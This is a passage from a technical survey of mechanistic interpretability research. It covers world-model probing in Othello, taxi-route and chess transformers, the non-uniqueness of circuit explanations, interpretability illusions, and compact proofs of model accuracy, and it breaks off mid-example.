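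The network represents the board more simply than the first probes had suggested. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, against about 75% with black and white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and a linear probe can't compute this exclusive or, just as it can't compute parity from the symbols of a string. The new labels also made editing the board representation easier. Adding a single vector at each layer reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

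Some of that accuracy is easy to achieve, because many discs keep their original colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the linear probe with a baseline that assumes no disc ever flips. The probe closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found very similar board features in seven kinds of language model trained on Othello, so the result isn't limited to one architecture.

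### Many local rules

Working out the board move by move would take up to 60 consecutive steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Finding which squares are occupied is easy to do in parallel. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares players have used, and right after those heads, a linear probe can tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. The colours of the discs are harder to work out because each depends on a chain of earlier flips.

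The network seems to compute the state of each square with many rules that each cover a small part of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe a hidden unit from earlier work that responds when a player has just taken A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The unit pushes the code for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs", meaning belonging to the player who has just moved. This rule doesn't check whose discs were on those squares, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

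Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically, by fitting each hidden unit with a decision tree up to four yes-or-no questions deep about the board. In one of the later layers, which mostly computes legal moves, the trees explained over 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 units. The researchers then chose a pattern that makes a certain move legal, such as a particular diagonal, and zeroed the units that respond to it. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, compared with 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The units are therefore fairly specific to their pattern. But in about two thirds of the positions with the chosen pattern, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so the network must have other ways to find it.

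Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs of this. From about move 30, the correct legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions late in the game, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the edit. From these results, they suggested that the network combines several circuits.

Othello-GPT also follows the rules least well late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises to 7.1% by move 58. This total can be much higher than the share of games in which its top choice is illegal. Othello-GPT thus represents and uses the game's hidden variable, but it doesn't compute that variable by following the steps of the game.

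### Directions through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers can learn a street map from directions. The map, of Manhattan, has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contains an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N, NW, E". The start and end points came from real taxi rides, but the researchers generated the routes in three ways: as shortest paths, as shortest paths after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and as random walks.

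These networks are not small. The one trained on shortest routes has 12 layers and 89 million parameters. The other two, including the random-walk network that the dispute later centred on, each have 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters.

All three did very well by the usual measures. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy. But a legal next move can be weak evidence that a network has a map of its world. For example, a game might have players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board.

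Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. In a world with fixed rules, two situations differ only if some series of moves is legal from one and not from the other. This gives two tests. In both, the network counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%.

- **Compression.** Two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The network should accept the same continuations after both.
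- **Distinction.** Two routes lead to different situations. Let B be the set of shortest continuations that are legal after the first route but not after the second. *Recall* is the share of B that the network accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. *Precision* is the share of the differences that the network makes between the two routes that are real.

They also tested detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, while making sure the taxi could still reach its destination. The last column of the table gives the share of routes that were legal when the probability of replacement was 75%.

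| Trained on | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall | Routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Noisy shortest routes | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 51% |

The network trained on shortest routes was especially fragile. When only 1% of turns were detours, the share of its routes that were legal fell from 99% to 66%.

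Finally, they tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a control, they took correct routes and changed turns at random, at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. The control rules out isolated random errors as the explanation, but it's still possible that the network has the right map and sometimes computes its position on it incorrectly.

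### The map inside the random-walk network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for that map in the activations of the same 48-layer network. For each intersection v, they averaged the activations over visits to v and subtracted the overall average to get a direction u_v. At layer 18, these directions identified 99.6% of the intersections correctly on at least 90% of visits. This result adds little on its own because the earlier linear probe had already reached 99%, but the interventions are more informative.

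The first one moves the taxi. Take two intersections, X and T, that are each one turn away from the destination but require different turns. When the taxi arrives at X, change the activations h at layer 11 to

h + 1.5u_T − 1.5u_X.

If the network uses this code, it should now choose the turn that leads from T to the destination. It did so in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the researchers used the directions of random intersections.

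A map also has to specify where each street leads. Beckmann and colleagues trained eight probes, one per compass direction, to predict which intersection the taxi would reach in that direction. The probes were right for 89.2% of legal turns at intersections left out of their training. Since a probe might compute part of the answer itself, the researchers also inserted the code for one intersection, gave the network a turn, and checked which intersection's code grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets.

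The network keeps track of its position by updating earlier estimates, instead of adding up all the turns from the start. When the researchers erased the position codes at earlier points of rides with about 30 turns, the accuracy of reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they erased all but the last six of those codes, accuracy was 91.7%.

The network encodes the direction of the destination separately, as an angle in a plane of activation space. The angle corresponds to a compass bearing, with a median error of 18°. Setting it by hand made the taxi travel in roughly the chosen direction. With the plane removed, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%. Removing a random plane had no effect. So following streets and reaching a destination depend on different parts of the activations,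 and a test that counts only illegal turns would miss the drop in arrivals.

### Interference between overlapping codes

The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a vector with 1,600 entries, and 90% of the variation among their codes lies in 244 dimensions. The intersections' directions can't all be perpendicular, so they overlap, which is called superposition. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour averages 48°, a cosine of about 0.67.

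Suppose that the activations contain the true intersection's direction with strength s, plus some noise. A wrong intersection whose direction has cosine c with the true one automatically receives a signal of cs. It becomes the more active of the two if

n_wrong − n_true > (1 − c)s,

where n_wrong and n_true are the contributions of the noise along the two directions. For c = 0.67 and s = 500, the noise has to make up a difference of 165. If s drops to 250, a difference of 83 is enough.

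Many such mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar codes. If the network confuses two of them, its next turn is still legal, and the earlier position estimates can then correct the mistake. The transformer in the previous section's corridor test tended to make the same kind of mistake.

The signal is weakest when the taxi has made many turns and is still far from its destination. This is rare in the training data, where the typical trip starts nine turns from its destination. The trips used to draw the map started 32 turns away, and a network trained on random walks also generates wandering routes. Beckmann and colleagues found that states at least 60 turns into a ride and 20 turns from the goal made up 0.1% of the states in ordinary rides and 5.4% of those in these test rides, but accounted for 57% of the illegal turns.

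They tested the explanation by trying both to cause illegal turns and to prevent them. Weakening the signal and adding noise caused illegal turns in rides that were going well. In rides that were about to go wrong, clearing the noise from the position code removed between 63% and 90% of the probability of an illegal turn, depending on the type of failure.

But overlap explains only some of these failures. In 25% of the illegal turns, the most active code belonged to a wrong intersection whose code overlapped with the true one, and in another 24% the right code was the most active but wrong ones still influenced the turn. In 29%, the most active code had almost no overlap with the true one (a median cosine of 0.08), and this type made up 49% of the illegal turns in the detour test. All the types involve a weak position signal combined with noise.

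### What a stronger position signal repairs

If the map is sound and the position signal is the problem, supplying the right position should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the true intersection at layer 11 after every turn and repeated the three behavioural tests.

| Test | Unaltered | True position reinforced | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides without an illegal turn, on the trips used to draw the map | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
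| Detours: rides that reach the destination | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The improvement is large for the first test and modest for the other two. More than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. The edit also supplies information that the network should have computed, so the result shows that the later layers can use an accurate position, but it doesn't show that the trained network can navigate without the edit.

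The researchers also argue that a low score on the compression test doesn't show that the network represents one intersection as two. In all 146 pairs of routes, the activations correctly identified the shared intersection after both routes, even though 94 of the pairs failed the test. A pair passes only if the network accepts every turn of 30 continuations, and long continuations run into the same difficult states as long rides. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. A high score can also mislead. A smaller network scored 0.40 very early in training, when fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on the streets, because it made the same mistakes after both routes.

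Vafa and colleagues could reply that, by their behavioural definition, a network has recovered the map only if it accepts exactly the legal routes, and this one doesn't, whatever its activations contain. The reanalysis doesn't dispute that, but it does show that incoherent routes don't imply an incoherent internal map, at least for the random-walk network. The network's directions would still include an illegal turn on 8.5% of long trips.

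A network can also behave better without having a better map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks trained on the same random walks, and Beckmann and colleagues compared two of them with the original. These also have 48 layers, but their vectors have only 384 entries. Their internal maps were about as good as the larger network's, yet they reached the destination in about 78% of detour rides. The difference was that they got their position wrong less often, at 0.6% and 0.2% of steps, compared with 1.5% for the larger network. This may be because they were trained on six passes over the data instead of one.

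Maze-solving transformers also have representations that they don't use reliably. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) found features that represent the connections in a maze. The networks could handle mazes with more connections than any in training when the researchers added the extra connections by activating these features, but failed when given the same mazes as ordinary input.

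### Training data that reveal less of the map

The defence of the random-walk network doesn't extend to the other two taxi networks. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measures to all three.

| | Shortest routes | Noisy shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified on at least 90% of visits | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Streets whose end point a probe can predict | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
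| Intersections whose code gives the exact set of legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Error when steering by the direction code | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Detour rides that reach the destination | 0% | 0.2% | 63.1% |

The original conclusion is much better supported here. All three networks have a usable code for the direction of the destination, but only the random-walk network also has a good map. The first row exaggerates the contrast because it counts only intersections that pass a strict threshold. In a separate test on the shortest-route network, a trained linear probe identified the position correctly on 92% of visits, compared with 54% for the averaged directions. The position is fairly easy to read in that network, but editing it redirected the next turn in at most 36% of cases.

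The amount of training can't explain the whole difference. The network trained on noisy shortest routes processed about 8.4 billion symbols, counting repeats, and the random-walk network 4.7 billion. A more likely reason is that shortest routes never include a turn that leads the wrong way. A turn missing from the data may be illegal or just inefficient, and a network can predict the routes without distinguishing the two.

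Othello has the same problem. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 110,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.2% of the time. Vafa and colleagues ran their tests on both Othello networks. The one trained on random games did well on compression and distinction and played nearly perfect games despite detours, while the championship network failed all of these tests. It had far fewer games to learn from, so strategy may not be the only cause of its failure.

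Chess fits this pattern less well. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers, each with 12 layers, on random games, human games, or games between chess programs. They then had an opponent play legal moves chosen to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. In ordinary games, the networks with the most training data predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. Yet the opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games. It succeeded in fewer than 40% against one trained on 16 million human games, so random games did not make the network more reliable. But the advantage of the network trained on human games depended on familiar positions. When games opened with 60 random moves, the opponent succeeded in 86% of them.

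Balogh and Jelasity also argue that the board a probe reads from these networks has little to do with the moves they choose. In one experiment, the opponent tried to make the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. For the three largest sets of games, only 2% to 19% of the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's board. This failure differs from that of a taxi network that mistakes its position, because here the probe can read the position and the move contradicts it. However, the probes read only the last layer, where the network may have finished using the board. In Othello, the most effective edits began at the fourth of eight layers. A similar edit in the middle layers of a chess network would show more directly whether its moves depend on the board.

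## Can several different explanations pass the same tests?

In statistics, a model is identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. For a given behaviour and set of tests, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes. Two explanations conflict if they name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

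Méloux and colleagues sort existing methods into two strategies. One is to look for a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interpret its parts, as in the automatic discovery methods described earlier. The other is to choose an algorithm first, then search the activations for places that respond to interchange interventions the way the algorithm's variables would.

### Two recipes for an exclusive or

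The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits x and y is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, so it is the parity of a two-symbol string. One recipe is "x or y, but not both". Another is "x without y, or y without x". A made-up network with four hidden units can contain both recipes:

| x, y | a = max(0, x + y) | b = max(0, x + y − 1) | u = max(0, x − y) | v = max(0, y − x) | Output: ½(a − 2b + u + v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
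| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the network answers 1 whenever its output is above ¼. If you delete u and v, the output falls from 1 to ½ in the middle rows, but every answer is still right. The same happens if you delete a and b instead. Each recipe therefore has its own perfect circuit, and six of the 16 possible sets of units get all four answers right.

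Single units can be ambiguous too. Unit a is above 0 when at least one bit is 1, and above 1 only when both are, so it could represent "or" or "and". Both readings fit the full network because the other three units already determine the answer.

Interventions are stricter. Suppose the base is 1, 0 and the source is 0, 1. Under the second recipe, setting "x without y" to its source value turns it off. Since "y without x" is already off, the answer should become 0. But a is 1 on both inputs and b is 0 on both, so the output stays at ½ or above whichever units you swap. The first recipe passes every such test, with "or" spread over a, u and v, and "and" in b.

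Méloux and colleagues' main example is a trained MLP with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to run every possible circuit on its own. They found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the consistent ways of reading its units as logic gates, and found 536 on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They then tried the other strategy, taking two algorithms for XOR and looking for where each could be placed in the network. Both algorithms passed every interchange intervention, with 159 perfect placements between them.

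Wider networks allowed more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, at least up to four functions. In a larger MLP that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

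These counts exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit with a spare unit counts as a new circuit, as a, b and u would in the network above. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added. The finding that two different algorithms passed every intervention in the same network is harder to discount.

### Any algorithm in any network

Swapping whole units works only if each variable has its own units, but many networks spread a variable over units that also serve other purposes. Distributed alignment search, a method by Geiger and colleagues, describes the activations in new coordinates before swapping. An invertible function φ, called the alignment map, converts activations into these coordinates. The researcher computes φ(h_b) for the base and φ(h_s) for the source, copies the chosen coordinates from φ(h_s) into φ(h_b), and uses φ⁻¹ to convert the result back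 to activations. An optimiser adjusts φ until the network's answers match the program's. Normally φ is a rotation, so each new coordinate is a weighted sum of units.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task can then be perfectly aligned with every network that meets five conditions:

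- The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinite.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

A flexible enough map can act as a lookup table because the activations identify the input. For each pair of base and source inputs, it sends the mixed coordinates to activations that produce the answer the algorithm requires. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network supplies only the inputs' identities and a way to produce each output.

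In practice, Sutter and colleagues didn't need the last condition. They used language models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a task in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, the algorithm reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. With rotations, the accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task.

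A difference between layers also disappeared when researchers used non-linear maps on a small MLP that decides whether two equality judgements agree. With rotations, they could find the judgements in the early layers but much less well in the third. With non-linear maps, they found them almost perfectly in every layer. One algorithm for this task stayed near 50% with every kind of map, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

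The obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps, though these would miss variables that some networks store non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect linear representations. For other cases, they know of no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. Testing on new inputs helps. The non-linear map did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from its training sentences, as one would expect of something close to a lookup table.

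*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) instead argues for accepting the theorem. In a minimal sense, the network does implement all these algorithms, since each map gives a researcher real control over the outputs. But to use an algorithm to predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs, a researcher needs its variables to correspond to something in how the network itself works, and this is the argument for restricting the maps.

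### A direction that the network doesn't use

Linear maps have a problem of their own. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a network of three hidden units that copies its input x:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is called dormant. Only the third carries the input to the output.

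To patch along a direction v of length 1, a researcher changes the base activations h to

h + ((h_s − h)·v) v,

where h_s are the source activations. Let the base input be 1 and the source input 5. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Now patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves the third unit alone. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5 again. The first unit supplied the difference between the inputs and the second passed it on, although neither contributes to the output in a normal run.

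Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on a task like the one with two names. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that carries the order of the names, once in the hidden units of an MLP and once in the residual stream. The table shows the percentage by which patching reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

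| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's hidden units | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that can't affect the queries of the attention heads that use the order of the names | 127.5% | 63.1% |

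In the third row, patching one direction moves the model almost halfway to the wrong name, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, does not. Either the layer doesn't normally pass on the order of the names, or two parts of it do and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues consider the second explanation unlikely. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's hidden layer have no effect on its output, so there are many disconnected directions that an optimiser could find.

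Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" because they think these directions are facts about how the network arranges its representations, and that a good method should find them. They also applied the test in the second row of the table to the three-unit network. The third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), fails the test, although Makelov and colleagues had called it faithful. The network's output depends only on the activations along (0, 2, 1). Removing the ineffective part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

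That result depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If you rescale it to length 1, as the definition of patching requires, the output is 5. What remains of the suspicious direction also points along (0, 2, 1), so it gives 5 after rescaling too. Even with rescaling, then, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions.

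GPT-2 is the better test case, and the two groups obtained nearly the same numbers on it. Wu and colleagues changed about 4% of answers with a direction in the MLP and 70% with one in the residual stream. They interpret the 4% as a failure to find anything, and add that the other measure, which tracks how far the model's preference moves, can show a 50% reduction when a probability only drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components normally contribute to an answer, so one that moves the preference halfway is important even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

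Researchers still disagree about whether an explanation should include a pathway that only an intervention activates. It may belong in an explanation used to control the model, but it shouldn't be part of an explanation of an ordinary run, because the second unit in the three-unit network is always 0 during such a run.

The steering direction can also be one that the model already uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a language model with one direction that separates "man" from "woman" and another that decides between "is" and "are". A linear map can join the two, so that swapping in a subject of the other gender changes the verb from singular to plural. The interventions then match a rule that the model doesn't follow. The researchers found such combinations in pretrained models for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly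 more flexible than rotations.

### Stand-ins that match until the inputs change

Researchers often replace part of a network with something simpler and study the replacement. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether these replacements still behave like the original on unfamiliar inputs. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to ten deep. The task was to choose the right closing bracket when the matching opening bracket was at least ten positions back. The attention head in the second layer attends mostly to the most recent unclosed bracket.

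They first simplified this head by keeping only the directions in which its queries and keys vary most. With four directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the network handles new patterns.

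A second simplification, which gave all the attention to the position with the highest score, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on new patterns too, and differed only on strings nested more deeply than any in training. The original got about 75% of those right, and the simplification got slightly more. The original's attention head often gave the correct bracket the highest score but spread too much attention over the others, and the simplification removed that spread.

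The gap also appeared in four-layer transformers trained on functions in the programming language Java. Simplified heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was a head that helps repeat names from earlier in the function. Simplifying it reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

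Friedman and colleagues simplified an existing component. A transcoder, by contrast, is a separate network trained to predict a layer's output from its input while keeping few of its own units active. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, tested transcoders on a layer that takes the absolute value of each input. Two units per input do this exactly:

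|xᵢ| = max(0, xᵢ) + max(0, −xᵢ).

On random inputs the transcoder found these units. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. Call this vector p. The transcoder now learned an extra unit that contributes

p · max(0, λ(p·x) − c),

for some constants λ and c. This unit responds to p and outputs p, so the transcoder has memorised one training example. The original layer has no such unit. The transcoder benefits because its training penalises active units, and one unit for p can do the work of three.

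With λ = 1 and c = 2, for example, this unit alone gives the right output for p. But if the third input drops to 0.8, the unit lowers all three outputs to 0.8, while the original layer would lower only the third. Other units would have to correct the mistake. Olah used this difference to discourage memorisation by penalising the transcoder when its Jacobian differed from the layer's. The Jacobian is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The penalty removed the memorising unit and left only small distortions in the others. The results are preliminary, and he doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in networks that store many features in overlapping directions.

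### How much evidence does a claim need?

Different networks can also need different explanations. In He and colleagues' 30 perfectly accurate parity networks, the smallest circuit has two, three or four units, depending on the network. In one of these networks, the smallest circuit shrank from four units to three between two training checkpoints, while accuracy stayed at 100%.

Part of this variety comes from the 90% cut-off for successful swaps. A set at 89.9% fails and one at 90.1% passes, so networks that differ only slightly may have circuits of different sizes.

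The same cut-off determines how hard it is to establish a claim such as "some set of at most three units carries the parity". He and colleagues define D* as the information per intervention that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one for which the claim is false, under the best choice of interventions. With a permitted error rate α, a procedure that is certain to confirm a true claim eventually needs, on average, at least

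log(1/α) / D*

interventions. If D* is 0, no amount of data from that kind of experiment is enough. This is the situation of someone who sees only inputs and outputs and wants to know which of two equivalent mechanisms produced them.

For one set of units, D* is the KL divergence between the true success rate and the cut-off. If the true rate is 95% and the cut-off 90%, D* is about 0.0167, and an error rate of 5% requires at least 180 interventions. If the true rate is 91%, D* is about 0.00057 and the minimum rises to over 5,200. Reducing the gap between the true rate and the cut-off by a factor of five therefore requires 29 times as many interventions, close to the inverse-square law that He and colleagues derive.

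Judging a claim by the success rate estimated from a fixed batch of inputs is much less safe. In language models with the GPT-2 small architecture, this shortcut accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

The wording of a claim also matters. Finding one set of three components that works proves that three are enough. Proving that no two are enough requires ruling out every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions in larger language models. He and colleagues certified 220 of the 223 claims they tested that a small set is enough, some with only a few dozen interventions. Such claims avoid the problem of identifiability because they are true as long as a small enough set exists, even if other sets also work and we don't know what the components compute.

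### Many circuits, one mechanism

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which are not small transformers. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by outputting D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. The researchers varied only how common the symbols were in the models' training data. In each model, they used ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, to find three circuits for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control, for a total of 75 circuits.

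The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare symbols were systematically larger, but these differences don't establish that the models handle rare and common symbols by different mechanisms. Connections found only for one band also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands didn't reveal different computations. Repeated runs of ACDC on the same band also gave different circuits, which suggests that each run finds one of many workable sets of connections.

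A negative result like this is informative only if the tests can detect a real difference, so the researchers built a case that had one. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the same tests detected the difference. The tests could still miss very small advantages on the language models, and they did not cover specialisation at particular positions or among features inside a component.

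Scoring a circuit with all of its components' outgoing connections, instead of only the selected ones, raised its apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. With so many extra connections, almost any circuit scores well, so comparing bands is not very informative. Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two circuits can get the higher faithfulness score, which is another reason not to treat the top-scoring circuit as the only one.

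This is a good argument against inferring different mechanisms from different wiring, and many of the 45,000 readings of the XOR network may be variants in the same sense. It doesn't settle what happens across networks, because Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits within each model, while He and colleagues compared separately trained models. It also doesn't cover the two XOR algorithms, which have different intermediate variables. Whether those two algorithms should count as one mechanism depends on the level of description, as it did for the clock and pizza algorithms.

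### When does it matter which explanation is right?

For some kinds of editing, it matters little which explanation is correct. Adding a vector to the activations can reliably change the output as intended even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. Makelov and colleagues showed that an edit to a model's weights can change a fact by activating a dormant pathway, even if the model doesn't store the fact there, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where a fact is stored. The explanation matters more when removing a behaviour. If someone found only a and b in the four-unit XOR network and deleted them, u and v would still compute the same function.

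Having several explanations is harmless for prediction as long as they agree on the inputs of interest. The stand-ins for the bracket network were good enough on familiar strings but misleading on new ones. The best check is therefore to test candidate explanations on inputs where they disagree, which requires having more than one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites encouraging work by Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and then used those variables to predict how the models handle altered versions of a task. For example, if the task asks whether a price lies between two others, an altered version could change the currency.

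Claims about the data are also uncertain because different procedures can produce the same labels, as flipping and counting do for parity. Méloux and colleagues list 56 formulas for XOR that a network of the size they studied could implement. Even if the tests singled out one of them as the network's formula, a different one might have produced the labels. Claims are safer when all the surviving explanations agree on them. For example, both recipes for XOR use both bits and treat them alike, though in this case we could learn that from the four labels without examining the network.

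## Can an explanation of a network be proved or scored?

Interventions check an explanation on a sample of inputs and swaps, and several explanations may pass. A more demanding test is to use the explanation in a proof. Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but the computation required grows with the number of inputs. Someone who knows how the network finds its answers should be able to skip most of this computation and still guarantee nearly the same accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to judge explanations, on the basis that a better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy, or both.

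The statement to prove has the form

Pr[ the network is right about x ] ≥ b,

for inputs x from a stated distribution. The proof has two parts. One is a theorem about a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number. It says that for any network of the given architecture, this number is never higher than the true accuracy. The other part is a record of running the program on the trained weights, which produces b. The record is by far the longer part, so the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it.

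A program that always returns 0 gives a valid but useless bound, which researchers call vacuous. Brute force, at the other extreme, runs the network on every input. Programs that rely on an explanation fall in between. A wrong explanation will make the bound low but can't make it false, because the program assumes the worst case wherever the explanation doesn't determine what a component does. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. Causal scrubbing instead fills these gaps with activations from random inputs and averages the results.

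### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 test networks to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The networks started from different random weights, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. Four numbers was the longest input for which Gross and colleagues could still run all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 cases.

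The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each step up in size multiplies the attention by about 3.4. If the input is a 20 and three 19s, the 20 therefore gets

1 / (1 + 3/3.4) ≈ 53%

of the attention, which is still more than the 19s get together. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the last number, although the head collects its information at that position.

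The first shortcut uses the fact that attention only averages. Take the input 5, 9, 20, 18. The researchers keep the largest number and the last one, and fill the other places with copies of at most one other number, as in 5, 5, 20, 18 and 9, 9, 20, 18. They prove that if the network is right about all these simplified inputs, it is also right about the original. That leaves roughly 64³ combinations to check instead of 64⁴, so they call this the cubic proof. The proof also assumes the worst order of the numbers, which weakens the result only slightly because order hardly matters.

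Going below 64³ means treating parts of the network separately and assuming the worst about each, even when the two worst cases can't occur together. Suppose a logit margin is f(y) + g(y, z), with these values:

| | f | g, depending on z |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1 | 10 | 0 or 1 |
| y = 2 | 0 | 10 or 11 |

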